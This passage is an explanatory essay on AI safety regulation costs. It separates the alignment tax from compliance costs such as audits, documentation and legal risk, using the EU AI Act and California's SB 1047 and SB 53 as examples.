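The 17% mixes the alignment tax with compliance cost, which is what it costs a company to satisfy the law, including documents, audits, lawyers and the risk of fines. Suppose a company builds a high-risk system for €1 million and spends €170,000 to meet the Act's requirements. Of that, €50,000 goes on accuracy tests it would have run anyway, €40,000 on new safety work, and €80,000 on documentation and outside assessment.

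The requirements then come to 17% of the development cost, the law adds 12%, and the alignment tax is 4%. Quoting 17% as the cost of AI safety makes the alignment tax look about four times as large as it is, while quoting only 4% hides most of what the law costs the company. Documentation costs and the alignment tax can't be separated perfectly, because documentation can make a system safer indirectly if it helps an assessor find a fault.

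The distinction matters even more for the American state laws, which mainly require plans, reports and disclosure from large developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also included a technical requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims.

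Costs of this kind hardly grow with the size of the model, so the percentage reported depends heavily on the base. Suppose a law requires staff and audits costing $5 million a year. That is 5% of a $100 million training run and 1% of $500 million in revenue. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it is less than 0.01%. An opponent of the law would probably cite the first percentage and a supporter the last. Neither could fairly apply their figure to a start-up, because these thresholds would normally exempt it.

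Legal risk is the easiest part to inflate. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with a 2% chance of one such penalty has an expected cost of no more than $20,000, but it can truthfully tell lawmakers that it could be fined $1 million. Regulators do this too, and the working paper lists the use of maximum instead of average costs among the reasons their forecasts run high.

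Mixing the two kinds of cost can also make a company look dishonest when it isn't. It might tell customers that its classifiers add 1% to its compute and tell a legislature that a safety law would be a heavy burden. Both could be true if the law mostly requires audits and reports. They would conflict only if the law mainly required the classifiers the company already runs. Showing that a company called a safeguard cheap in a product announcement and expensive in a policy submission requires comparing estimates for the same safeguard, base and date, since overhead can fall a lot in a year.

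Lawmakers could make compliance cost estimates much easier to check later. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the follow-up study when a rule is adopted, because the necessary data often don't exist afterwards. When the EPA (2014) reviewed four of its own rules, it had trouble separating what companies spent on pollution control from other investments made at the same time. AI companies would have the same trouble with safety work that also improves the product. A legislature could ask them to record spending on compliance, safety engineering and ordinary testing separately, starting the day a law takes effect, and to report what they were already spending on each before then.
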